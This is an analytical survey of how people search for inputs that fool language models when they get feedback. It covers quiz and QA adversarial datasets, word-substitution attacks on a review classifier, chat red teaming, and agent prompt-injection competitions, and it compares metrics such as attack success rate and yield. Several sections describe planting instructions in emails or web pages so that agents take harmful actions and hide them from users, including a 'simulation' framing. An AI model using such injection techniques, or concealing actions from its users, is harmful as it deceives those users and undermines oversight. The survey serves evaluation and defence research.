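# How people search for inputs that fool language models when they get feedback

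## The attack loop and how success is counted

Language models fail in ways their developers do not foresee, and a common way to find these failures is to have people search for them. A company or research group gives people access to a model, tells them what counts as a failure, and lets them write inputs until the model produces one. Some are crowdworkers who earn a few dollars per task; others are quiz enthusiasts, trained analysts, or security specialists competing for prize money. The inputs they find show how robust the model is and give developers examples for training the next one. The practice is called red teaming when the aim is to make an AI system behave in ways its developer wants to prevent. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as a central method of evaluating generative AI.

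An attacker is anyone who writes inputs meant to make a model fail, even if their purpose is friendly, and the target model is the model that receives those inputs. The attacker writes or edits an input, sends it, and sees some or all of the target model's response. What the attacker sees is called feedback, and it may be only a label such as "positive", a confidence score, or a whole reply in prose. One input and its feedback make up one attempt. The attacker then changes the input and tries again until the model fails, time runs out, or the attacker gives up.

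*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) follows one author through this loop. The author was writing a quiz question whose answer was Johannes Brahms, while a question-answering system updated its guess as the text grew. The first draft named an archivist who appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the system answered correctly almost at once. The author replaced the name with a description of the archivist's post and added a detail about the music, and the system guessed Chopin. A later sentence gave the title of a Brahms work in English, which led the system back to the right answer. When the author put the title back into German, the system got the answer wrong again. The question was still fair for a human quiz player, so it counts as an adversarial example, which is an input that the target model gets wrong and that people still judge correctly.

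This is a search because writers see the model's response as they write. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from adversarial filtering, where people write their examples first and a model later selects the ones that are hard for it, so the writers learn nothing from the filter about where the model is weak.

### Three versions of the task

In the first version, the attacker edits an existing text under constraints. For example, in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), attackers edited film reviews to change the verdict of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They had to preserve each review's meaning, and could swap single words but not add or delete any.

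In the second version, the attacker writes a new example from scratch. Bartolo and colleagues gave crowdworkers a Wikipedia passage and had them write a question about it and highlight the answer. The target model then selected its own answer from the passage. Software compared the two answers using an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the worker's answer with the share of the worker's words that appear in the model's. A score above 40% counted as a win for the model. If the worker highlighted "New York" and the model returned "New York City", the score was 80% and the worker had to try again. Workers received two dollars for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. They succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, the weakest of three models, and 44.0% of the time against RoBERTa, the strongest, which dates from 2019.

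In the third version the attacker steers a chat model or an agent towards a forbidden result. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. After each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). An agent is a model that can use tools and act on what it reads, so it can also be attacked through text it comes across during its work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which participants planted such text in an email, a web page or a code file and never spoke to the agent as its user. In most scenarios they had to make the agent take one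 specified harmful action and keep any trace of it out of its final answer.

Success is harder to define in the third version because a conversation has no correct answer, so somebody has to decide whether the outcome is bad enough to count. In the other two, a failure is usually a mismatch between the model's output and a known answer, such as the sentiment of a film review or the answer to a question about a passage. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and relied on the attackers' own judgement. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second, automatic judge to score the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10, with 7 as the threshold.

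### Searching without seeing inside

In all three versions the attacker is a black-box searcher. Mozes and colleagues use the usual definitions, in which a black-box attacker sees only a model's labels or confidence scores, while a white-box attacker has access to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Without the parameters, an attacker can't calculate how a small change to each word would affect the output, so it has to try the change and observe the result.

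Let *f* be the target model and *g* be whatever the interface passes on from its output. The attacker sends an input *x*₁, sees *g*(*f*(*x*₁)), and uses that result to choose *x*₂. By attempt *t*, the attacker has *t* − 1 pairs of inputs and observed results, plus whatever they knew or suspected at the start. Because *g* depends on the interface, two people attacking the same *f* through different interfaces have different problems to solve.

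The boundary is less clear than the term suggests. The interface in *Trick Me If You Can* highlighted the words that mattered most to the model's guess. For one of its two models, it identified those words using gradients, which can only be calculated with access to the parameters. The question writers never saw the parameters, but they got a hint (information meant to guide the next attempt) that came from inside the model. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the context of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation leading up to the planted text and told them exactly which action to bring about, which is more than most real attackers would know.

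### Why people, and how the practice grew

Software can run the same loop faster than people can. The early reason for using people anyway was that they wrote better text. Automatic edits tend to break the sentence or change its meaning, and they vary only as far as the rule or model behind them allows. When Wallace and colleagues ran quiz questions through a network built to rewrite syntax, 3% of the results were valid paraphrases. People also needed fewer attempts, about 11 per successful film review, whereas each of four programs needed about 293 or more. The case for using people has since weakened. Of the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI to attack other models, and it succeeded in far more scenarios from the competition just described than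 the human participants had. They add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the trained attacker misses. This seems to me the better argument for keeping people, because a program can search one problem thoroughly and still miss a new one. People also write the instructions that automated attackers follow, and in Feffer and colleagues' simulations, properties of those instructions, such as length, predicted how often the attacks worked.

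The practice started with classifiers, programs that put a label on a text or a case. Beat the Machine, a 2015 project, challenged people to find the "unknown unknowns" of a predictive model. Question answering followed, with the quiz writers of 2018 and the Wikipedia questions of 2020. Adversarial NLI also used the method, and its organisers repeated the search each time they retrained the model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a standing benchmark, a website where anyone could attack current models on four language tasks, see the reaction immediately and have other people check the result. Ganguli and colleagues, who credit this earlier work on classifiers as an inspiration, extended the search to chat assistants in 2022. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public challenge held that March and April, sponsored by the UK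 AI Security Institute and leading laboratories, in which participants attacked agents in 44 simulated scenarios and again received feedback in real time.

### Three ways to count

Three measures recur in this literature, and they answer different questions.

*Attack success rate* = items on which the target model fails ÷ items attacked

*Validated model error rate* = failures that independent people confirm ÷ all examples submitted

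*Yield* = confirmed failures ÷ attempts, hours or dollars spent

Suppose attackers submit 100 examples in 5 hours, 40 of them fool the target model, and independent people confirm 25 of the 40. The attack success rate is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. The validated model error rate is 25 ÷ 100, or 25%. The yield is 25 ÷ 5, or 5 valid failures an hour. If the attackers needed four attempts for each example they submitted, the yield per attempt is 25 ÷ 400, or one valid failure in 16 attempts. If a new tool raised the attack success rate to 60% but confirmed failures stayed at 25, it would only have added 20 examples that fooled the model but were not confirmed.

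The first two measures give different counts, and the size of the gap varies. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers ask questions about photographs that a model would get wrong. The workers claimed success on 33,074 of 75,669 examples, or 43.71%. Two other people then checked each claim, with a third to break ties. They also judged whether the question needed the image and could be answered from it. That left 28,522 successes, or 37.69% of all examples, so the checkers rejected about one claim in seven. Each confirmed model failure took 226 seconds on average, or about 16 an hour, not counting the checkers' time.

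A stricter check also lowers the number of successes counted. Bartolo and colleagues accepted a question if at least one of three validators gave an answer matching the original. Between 82.63% and 87.95% of questions passed, with the lowest share among those written against the strongest model. They checked only the validation and test sets, so some of the 36,000 questions they collected may be invalid. At a total cost of about $27,000, that gives at most 1.3 valid failures per dollar.

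Kiela and colleagues treat the validated model error rate as a measure of the model, with a lower rate meaning fewer weaknesses. This holds only while the attackers and the interface stay the same, because a low rate can come from bored attackers as well as from a robust model. Rates on their four tasks ranged from 33.24% for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) to 43.90% for hate speech, and they warn against comparing these rates because the interfaces and target models differed.

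With chat models and agents, the denominator needs even more care, because one person may make dozens of attempts at a single goal. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and ask for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. After duplicates were removed, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions for judging and 8,648 successes, so 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts and call the result an attack success rate, although it is closer to a yield per attempt, with successes confirmed by automatic judges instead of humans. For Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but attackers broke it at least once on 13 of 37 goals, or 35.1%.

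*GPT-Red* uses the second kind of count in its tests of repeated querying, where a scenario is a success if at least one attack on it works. This success rate can only rise with more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts would work about 39% of the time. Real attackers learn between attempts, so their attempts are not independent. People and software are also harder to compare when they face different tests. In the competition that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes, a human attack counted only if the agent also finished its user's original task, but automated attacks did not have to meet this condition.

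## What attackers are shown after an attempt, and what it rewards

Organisers differ widely in how much of the target model's reaction they show attackers. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, evaluation ranges from a yes-or-no flag that the evaluator sets afterwards to a numeric score that is fed back into the attack loop. What attackers see affects what they try next. It also affects what they aim for, because people work towards whatever they are shown as a success.

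### Verdicts and scores

The simplest feedback is whether the model got the input right or wrong. Suppose an attacker changes one word in a positive film review, and the model's confidence that the review is positive drops from 97% to 70%. The label is still "positive", so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell this edit from one that did nothing, and may well undo it. The best they can do is make larger or more varied changes until the label flips, then undo some of them to find out which ones mattered.

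A bare verdict carries especially little information when success is rare. In information theory, the average information in a yes-or-no answer depends on the probability *p* of a yes:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A yes-or-no verdict gives an attacker at most one bit of information, when both answers are equally likely. If 3.2% of attempts succeed, as in the 2026 competition on agents, it gives about 0.2 bits, because the answer is nearly always no and the attacker could have guessed it. So attackers learn least from bare verdicts against the most robust models, where they most need guidance.

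A confidence score lets attackers see whether they are getting closer before any attempt succeeds. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage and a label (definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither), and asked for a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label, which showed how sure the model was and which wrong answer it was closest to choosing. Writers had up to 5 tries in the first round and 10 in later ones. They needed 5.7 tries on average to produce a confirmed model error, with a median of 3.

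An attacker who sees a score can keep an edit that lowered the model's confidence and build on it. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* pushed participants to work this way by requiring at least 15 rounds of word substitutions on each review and showing them how each round affected the model's prediction. If the rules allow it, an attacker can also remove one word at a time and see how the confidence changes, which is a manual way to measure the word saliency that some interfaces display as a hint.

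Small improvements may not lead to an input that fools the model. A series of edits might lower the model's confidence to 60% and then lower it no further, when a very different sentence would have fooled the model immediately.

### When people explore and when they refine

Anyone who searches with a score has to choose between exploring (trying something unlike the earlier attempts) and refining (making small changes to the best attempt so far). In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) observed how people make this choice in a game where players guess a hidden word. The loop is similar to an attacker's because each guess returned a number that the player could use to choose the next one, although nobody was trying to make a model fail.

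There were ten hidden words, including "river", "compass" and "metamorphosis", and each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. The score for a guess was its cosine similarity to the hidden word in Word2Vec, multiplied by 201.69. Word2Vec is a model that represents words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings end up close together. The organisers kept the maximum score secret so that players would keep searching even after finding the word. From the second round on, players also saw the best earlier guess as a hint. Of the 503 participants, 210 played single rounds in a chain, with a different person in each round, and 179 played all ten rounds of one game alone. The other 114 unknowingly shared their games with an AI player, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

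Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, then labelled the strategy in each round. When the hint had a low score, people more often jumped to a different category of word or mixed several strategies. When the score was higher, they more often refined the hint by staying close to it. A hint worth 100 points more went with about 6 percentage points more refining in the human chains (95% interval 3 to 10) and about 11 percentage points more among people playing alone (5 to 14), which is a clear shift but not a large one. Gemini, playing only with copies of itself, refined in 99% of rounds almost regardless of the score, and these games ended with the lowest scores of all.

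A model, not the players, labeled the strategies, so the labels are guesses about what people were doing. Li and colleagues also did not assign hint scores at random. Low scores are more common early in a game, when players might explore anyway. Since everyone saw a score, the game can't show how people would have searched with only a right-or-wrong verdict.

### Reading the reply

Chat models usually return a whole reply, which gives the attacker much more information than a label would. A flat refusal, a misunderstanding and a partial answer are all failures for the attacker, but each suggests a different next attempt. After a misunderstanding, the attacker can reword the request. After a partial answer, they can continue from there, and if a refusal includes a reason, they know what to change.

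People who attack an agent may see what it does as well as what it says. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the agent reads it. Seven expert red teamers attacked agents through an interface that displayed the agent's response and its tool-call trace, the record of which tools it had used. From the trace, an attacker can see that an agent began the harmful action but got a detail wrong, even if nothing in its reply looks unusual. In 144 hours, the experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model. That is 2.7 successes an hour. The total cost was roughly $20,000, or about $52 per success. All seven experts had the trace, so we can't tell from these figures how much it helped.

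Even a full reply may not show whether an attack worked. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, found that what counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. Professionals looked for "failure modes", and hobbyists often wanted the model to obey them. To be sure of a result, attackers would run the model in a coding environment where they could write the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) themselves. This helps, for example, when the goal is to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, because the model may invent some and only a person who has the real ones can tell the difference.

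### Partial results

Some organisers hide the reply and report how far the attack got. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants wrote emails containing malicious instructions, with the aim of making an AI email assistant call a tool without authorisation. Participants never saw the assistant's reply. They received a flag for each stage of the attack, and a "no" at any stage narrows down what to change:

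| Stage | What a "no" implies | A sensible next change |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | The assistant never read the attack | Make the email more relevant to the user's request |
| The defence did not detect it | The defence recognised the attack | Disguise the instruction better |
| The assistant called the tool | The assistant read the email but did not act | Put the instruction differently |
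| The recipient was correct | The assistant acted but used the wrong address | Make the address clearer |
| The content was correct | The message went out with the wrong text | Make the required text clearer |

If an attack passes the stages in order, five flags can produce six different results, compared with two for a single pass-or-fail verdict. An attacker whose email reached the tool call can keep the wording that got it past the defence and work on the rest. But each flag shows only whether the email passed that stage, so an email that the defence barely caught looks the same as one it caught easily.

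Failed submissions carried no penalty, and participants used some of them only to probe the defences, so a low success rate in this challenge may partly reflect that probing. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) also told participants that they could submit through a website or from their own programs, so the number of submissions is not a count of attempts made by hand. In one variant, a single email had to evade several defences at once. A flag that only reports detection is less useful there, because the attacker still has to work out which defence caught the email.

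### Free trials and judged submissions

An automatic judge can also decide whether an attempt meets the organisers' whole definition of success. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues' agent competition combined its program with a language model that scored the visible reply. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model.

Attackers saw the scores next to the agent's reply, and the scores gave them more information than a pass or fail would. In one scenario's rubric for concealment, 0 or 1 meant the agent had openly identified the planted instruction, refused it or warned the user. A 4 to 6 meant it had complied but given some sign of where the instruction came from, and 7 or more counted as success. An attacker who scored 5 could therefore keep the part of the attack that produced the action and work on what the agent told the user afterwards.

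This separation matters because attempts fail the two requirements at different rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge of the reply. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in at most 3% of attempts, and only 24% of those also passed the second judge. Someone attacking Opus who saw only the final verdict would rarely learn that an attempt had met one of the two requirements.

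Participants could make an attempt without asking for a verdict. Dziemian and colleagues call each attempt a chat and each request for a verdict a submission. The 464 participants had 271,588 chats, made 67,634 submissions and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once every 31 chats and once every 8 submissions.

Attackers submitted about one in four of their chats. Reading the replies evidently helped them discard failures, but seven out of eight submissions still failed, so attackers either misjudged many of their results or submitted doubtful ones in case they passed. The count of successes also excludes any attack that worked but was never submitted.

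Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. The group's success rate did not rise steadily, though participants were free to move to harder scenarios or models, which could have hidden any learning from the feedback. Successes against several models rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have discovered an effective strategy and then reused it. In the clearest case, one participant made 63 nearly identical successful attacks that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This resembles refining in the word game, where players with a good hint stayed close to it, but this attacker reused the strategy on different problems.

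### Fooling the model without finding a failure

Labels and confidence scores are seriously flawed guides because they reward a changed output even when the new output is correct. The easiest way to change a model's answer can be to edit the input so that the correct answer changes too. For example, if an attacker edits a positive film review until it reads as negative, a model that now answers "negative" is correct, but the interface still reports a success.

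A score can even lead attackers towards this mistake. A good model should become less confident as a text becomes more ambiguous, so small edits that add ambiguity improve the attacker's score and look like progress. The attacker may end up with an input whose right answer nobody can agree on. The problem is smaller for agents, because a program can check whether an agent sent the email or ran the command. But it remains wherever success depends on a judgement, such as whether a reply is harmful or whether it conceals what the agent did.

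The usual correction is to have other people answer the same question independently. Nie and colleagues showed each apparent model error to two verifiers. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie, and if the verifiers and the writer still could not agree, the organisers discarded the example. The model appeared to be wrong on 18.54% of all examples, but verifiers confirmed errors on only 9.52%, about half as many.

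The gap between apparent and confirmed errors depends on how hard the model is to fool. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, 29.68% of examples were apparent errors and 18.33% were confirmed ones. In the second round, the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%. The confirmed rate fell by more than half but the unconfirmed rate fell by only a quarter, so the share of claimed successes that failed verification rose from 38% to 51%. The passages and the number of tries allowed also changed, so the stronger model may not be the whole explanation. But the pattern is what one would expect if writers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate while real failures become rarer. If so, checking becomes more important as models improve, because writers' mistakes make up a growing share of the apparent successes.

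Verification also has to reach attackers to change how they search. Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only for model errors that other people had confirmed, which gave writers a reason to check their own work. But the live feedback still rewarded any error, because the task ended as soon as the model gave the wrong label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, separate crowdworkers judged the edited reviews after the attackers had finished, which made the results easier to interpret but could not help the attackers write better examples. Feedback was fastest in the study by Dziemian and colleagues, where participants could request a verdict, see the scores and change the attack straight away.

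Human verifiers make mistakes too, and they may reject an example because it is difficult. In *Adversarial NLI*, one writer had a passage explaining that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons. The writer stated that melee weapons are good for both kinds of fighting, which the passage contradicts, but the model labeled the statement correct. One of the first two verifiers thought the passage left the matter open, and the example was kept because a third verifier agreed with the writer. A rule requiring the first two to agree would have discarded a real model error.

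A judge model is faster and cheaper, but its threshold is partly a matter of choice. Dziemian and colleagues chose 7 out of 10 based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data. They also removed the planted text from the conversation before the judge saw it, which should make it harder for an attack on the agent to influence the judge. If attackers see the scores, they may learn what satisfies the judge, just as attackers who see a confidence score learn what changes a classifier's output, and this can differ from what the organisers wanted to find.

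A result may also fail to repeat even when the verdict on it is correct. The competition tested each attack only once per model. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. For the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again, about the same rate as for several weaker models. A single success shows that a model can fail, but estimating how likely that failure is requires running the attack several times.

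### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied what human attackers see while keeping their task and pay the same. Projects that gave different kinds of feedback also used different models, attackers and rules, so comparing their success rates can't show which kind of feedback works best.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) provides the nearest comparison. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to write questions with the older language model BERT in the loop, with a similar model called ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions per passage and received the same base pay of $0.75. Workers with a model also earned $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. Any difference between the groups could therefore come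 from the feedback, the bonus or the instruction to fool a model. Workers also earned the bonus before anyone had confirmed their answers. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions after each batch, and the organisers discarded all of a worker's questions if at least a fifth of the checked ones were wrong.

Kaushik and colleagues studied whether adversarial questions make better training data, but their results also give a rough indication of whether feedback produces more failures. The original BERT model gave an exactly matching answer to 29.6% of a random sample of questions from the group trying to fool it, and to 32.5% of questions about the same passages from the group with no model. With 1,130 questions in each sample, that three-point gap could be due to chance. The sample also included only passages on which at least one worker had fooled BERT, which should make the adversarial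 group look more successful than it was. Feedback and a bonus together may have added little, though the test involved only one kind of task and a model that is now very old.

Two other experiments come close. Li and colleagues varied what their AI players learned from earlier rounds, replacing the best guess with the full history of guesses, a single word of advice or several sentences of advice. None of these made a significant difference, but the players were not people and still received a score after every guess. Feffer and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed in their simulations and varied only the instructions. Before the main experiment, they found that their attacker model's prompts failed when sent unchanged, so they added a method that refines each prompt over repeated attempts against the target. This suggests that feedback can matter a great deal to an automated attacker, but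 it was part of setting up the study, not a controlled comparison. It also doesn't show how much a person gains from a score, a reply or a stage flag.

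## Editing one word at a time

The most detailed record of people searching with a confidence score comes from the film-review experiment in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. A year later, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) reanalysed its data to see which words people had replaced, where and when. In the original experiment, people needed far fewer queries than the four programs they were compared with but produced fewer valid failures. The size of both gaps depends heavily on the counting method.

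### The task

The experimenters recruited 43 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All had completed more than 1,000 jobs with an approval rate above 98%. The target model was a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, trained on reviews from the film site IMDb. It classified 93.8% of unseen reviews correctly. Each worker received four reviews, starting with the shortest. Technical errors spoiled two submissions, which left 170.

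Besides the model's prediction and confidence, the interface showed each word's saliency as a colour. The experimenters measured saliency by replacing the word with a placeholder outside the model's vocabulary instead of removing it. Each review required at least 15 rounds, during which workers could switch the colours off and undo their edits.

Participants first did three practice tasks. They began by writing reviews with a given sentiment, and the model classified 90% of these as intended. Next they wrote reviews meant to fool the model, and 80% did. Then they replaced words in existing reviews, with no rule about meaning or grammar, and the success rate rose to 86%. In the final task they again replaced words but had to preserve the review's meaning and keep it grammatical, and the success rate fell to 48.8%.

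The 86% is poor evidence of the model's weaknesses, because a worker with no rule to follow could turn a bad review into a good one. The fall to 49% is more informative. The rule itself probably made the task harder, since the model and the interface had not changed and workers had more practice by then.

Academic researchers with experience in language processing also tried the final task and succeeded even less often than the crowdworkers, though the experimenters give no figure for them. Perhaps the researchers followed the rule about meaning more strictly, which would give them fewer successes but make a larger share of those successes valid. Checking this would require readers to judge the researchers' edits.

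The work also took longer than the experimenters expected. They paid $12.40 for the whole job, which they thought would take less than an hour, but workers spent an average of 111 minutes on the final task alone. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so some people took much longer than average, or left the page open while doing something else.

### Four programs with the same job

A program that replaces words has an enormous number of options. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the count: if a text has *W* words and each word has *T* possible substitutes, there are

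(*T* + 1)^*W* − 1

altered versions. For a review of 87 words with ten substitutes each, that is about 4 × 10⁹⁰. No program can try them all, so each needs a rule for deciding what to try next. The experimenters ran four programs on the same 170 reviews, all with their default settings:

- **TextFooler** deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence changes, then works down from the most influential word, replacing each with a close synonym of the same part of speech until the verdict flips.
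- **BAE** also ranks words by their influence on the model, but takes its replacements from BERT, which can predict the words that would fill a gap.
- **Genetic** keeps a population of altered reviews, changes words in them at random places, and combines the most successful ones to make the next generation.
- **SememePSO** swaps words that share sememes, or minimal units of meaning. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many altered versions of a text each borrow words from their own best earlier form and from the best form any of them has found.

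BAE can also insert words, but the experimenters used a variant that only replaces them, so that it faced the same restriction as the people.

These programs differ in which replacement words they allow and in how they search, and the allowed words can matter more. Yoo and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the source of synonyms. Against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, a search that ranked words by deletion, as TextFooler does, succeeded on 33.7% of texts when each new word had to be very close in meaning to the old one, and on 91.9% with a looser source of synonyms. Replacing that search with a particle swarm raised the two figures only to 47.2% and 96.6%. A high success rate may therefore reflect permissive rules more than a better search method. The crowdworkers had only a written instruction to preserve the meaning, so each had to decide how strictly to apply it.

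### How many failures were valid

Next, 120 independent crowdworkers rated the sentiment of the resulting texts from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and another 120 rated how natural each text sounded. Each text received between three and four ratings on average. The experimenters counted the sentiment as preserved if the average sentiment rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label.

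The validated model error rate is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that preserved sentiment. Here, it is also the number of valid failures per review attacked. For people, it is 0.488 × 0.58, or about 28%.

| Attacker | Fooled the model | Successes that preserved sentiment | Valid failures per 100 reviews | Drop in naturalness (points out of 5) | Edited reviews with more grammar errors than the original |
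|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28 | 0.50 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92 | 0.67 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35 | 0.20 | 92.4% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33 | −0.16 | 37.1% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82 | 0.17 | 22.4% |

People fooled the model more often than BAE and Genetic did, but they came last once readers had checked which reviews were valid. TextFooler produced more than three times as many valid failures as people did from the same texts.

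When people fooled the model, readers' ratings of the review's sentiment moved by 1.15 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the programs. When people failed, the ratings moved by only 0.35 points, and 90% of their edits preserved the sentiment. So people seem to have often fooled the model by changing what the review said, as one would expect from an interface that rewards any flipped label.

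These percentages exclude 80 texts whose average rating was exactly 3.0, and the experimenters do not say how many came from each attacker. A review that readers rate exactly in the middle has arguably lost its sentiment. Counting these texts as invalid would lower the rates, probably most for humans, because people's successful edits moved the ratings furthest.

The experimenters conclude that people produce adversarial examples "comparable to state-of-the-art attacks". That holds for naturalness and, roughly, for grammar. An automatic checker found an average of 10.8 errors in the original reviews and 11.2 in the human edits, about the same as for Genetic and SememePSO and well below BAE's 15.0. But the naturalness comparison rests on few examples and covers only reviews that had passed the sentiment check, which excludes 42% of human successes. Genetic scored 0.55 standard deviations higher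 than people on naturalness, with an interval from 1.22 higher to 0.12 lower, which is too wide to establish either that the two differ or that they are alike.

Later summaries made the claim stronger. In 2022, Mozes and colleagues wrote that human examples do not differ from automated ones once sentiment, grammar and naturalness are taken into account. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues reversed the result in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), where they cite the experiment as showing that human edits remained valid more often than automated ones. The experiment's own figures for this are 58% for people and 82% to 93% for the programs.

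Better evidence that the programs' validity was overstated comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). The study showed 378 people texts from nine word-replacement programs, including the four above. Readers gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 84.2% of those from the faster version of Genetic, which the film-review experiment used. These shares are slightly below the earlier figures, but the share was 63.5% for SememePSO and only 55.4% for BAE. Readers gave the original label to only 88.8% of unaltered texts.

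At these rates, BAE would drop to about 24 valid failures per 100 reviews, slightly fewer than people produced, while TextFooler would still have about 85 and SememePSO about 64. This is only a rough check because it combines two experiments. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, which give readers less context to offset one odd word. Human edits might also have done worse on such short texts.

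Preserving a review's sentiment is also easier than preserving its meaning, which is what the crowdworkers had to do. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers how well the altered texts kept the original meaning, TextFooler averaged 2.47 and BAE 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 4. Readers suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. So TextFooler's 92 valid failures keep the review's verdict on the film, but many would still look strange to a reader.

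### One review, five attacks

A film review from the 2021 experiment illustrates the difference between sentiment and meaning. The reviewer recommends the film to anyone who has trouble sleeping, praises only its electric planes, and wonders how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies" they have seen. Readers rated the original review 1.9 for sentiment and 4.5 for naturalness.

TextFooler changed a single word, "dullest", to "neatest", and the model classified the review as positive. SememePSO got the same result by changing that word to "deepest". Readers rated both versions 1.0 for sentiment, the lowest possible score, because a review that recommends a film as a cure for insomnia is negative even with one word of praise. BAE replaced "dullest" with the word fragment "liest", which also fooled the model, and readers still rated that version 3.7 for naturalness.

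Genetic changed 14 words and failed. One change turned "pop in this movie" into "dad in this movie", presumably because "pop" can also mean father. Readers rated the result 1.5 for naturalness.

The human attacker made seven replacements and succeeded. "Dullest" became "simplest", "boggles" became "amazes", "neat" became "clever", and "sweet" became "delightful". The other three changes, in the opening lines, had little to do with sentiment (for example, "trouble" became "difficulty"). Readers rated the edited review 1.4 for sentiment and 4.3 for naturalness, as natural as SememePSO's version.

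All four successful attackers replaced "dullest", which suggests that the model's verdict depended on this one word. The programs that deleted each word in turn could find it directly. The person may have found it from the colours, by trying several words, or by reading, but the final text doesn't show which. The person's edit kept the sentiment, which many successful human edits did not, so this example makes people look better at the task than they were on average.

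### Counting queries

The experiment is known for its result on efficiency. A query is one request to the target model for a prediction, and a person normally makes one per round.

| Attacker | Queries per successful review | Queries per failed review | Queries per valid failure, with failed reviews included (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.9 | 17.5 | 50 |
| TextFooler | 515 | 1,821 | 570 |
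| BAE | 293 | 436 | 1,060 |
| Genetic | 3,558 | 8,069 | 19,300 |
| SememePSO | 140,956 | no failures | 172,000 |

The published averages, in the first two columns of figures, cover only edited reviews that kept their original sentiment, so they leave out the successes that readers rejected. The headline figure of 10.9 also leaves out the reviews on which people never fooled the model. Someone who wants valid failures has to spend effort on all of these too.

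The last column roughly estimates the number of queries per valid failure, including those used in unsuccessful attempts. People fooled the model on about 83 reviews and failed to fool it on 87. At the published averages of 10.9 queries per successful attempt and 17.5 per unsuccessful one, they used about 2,430 queries to find about 48 valid failures. This assumes that the excluded reviews took as many queries as the included ones. By this estimate, people needed about 50 queries per valid failure and TextFooler about 570, a ratio of about 11 to 1 rather than 47 to 1.

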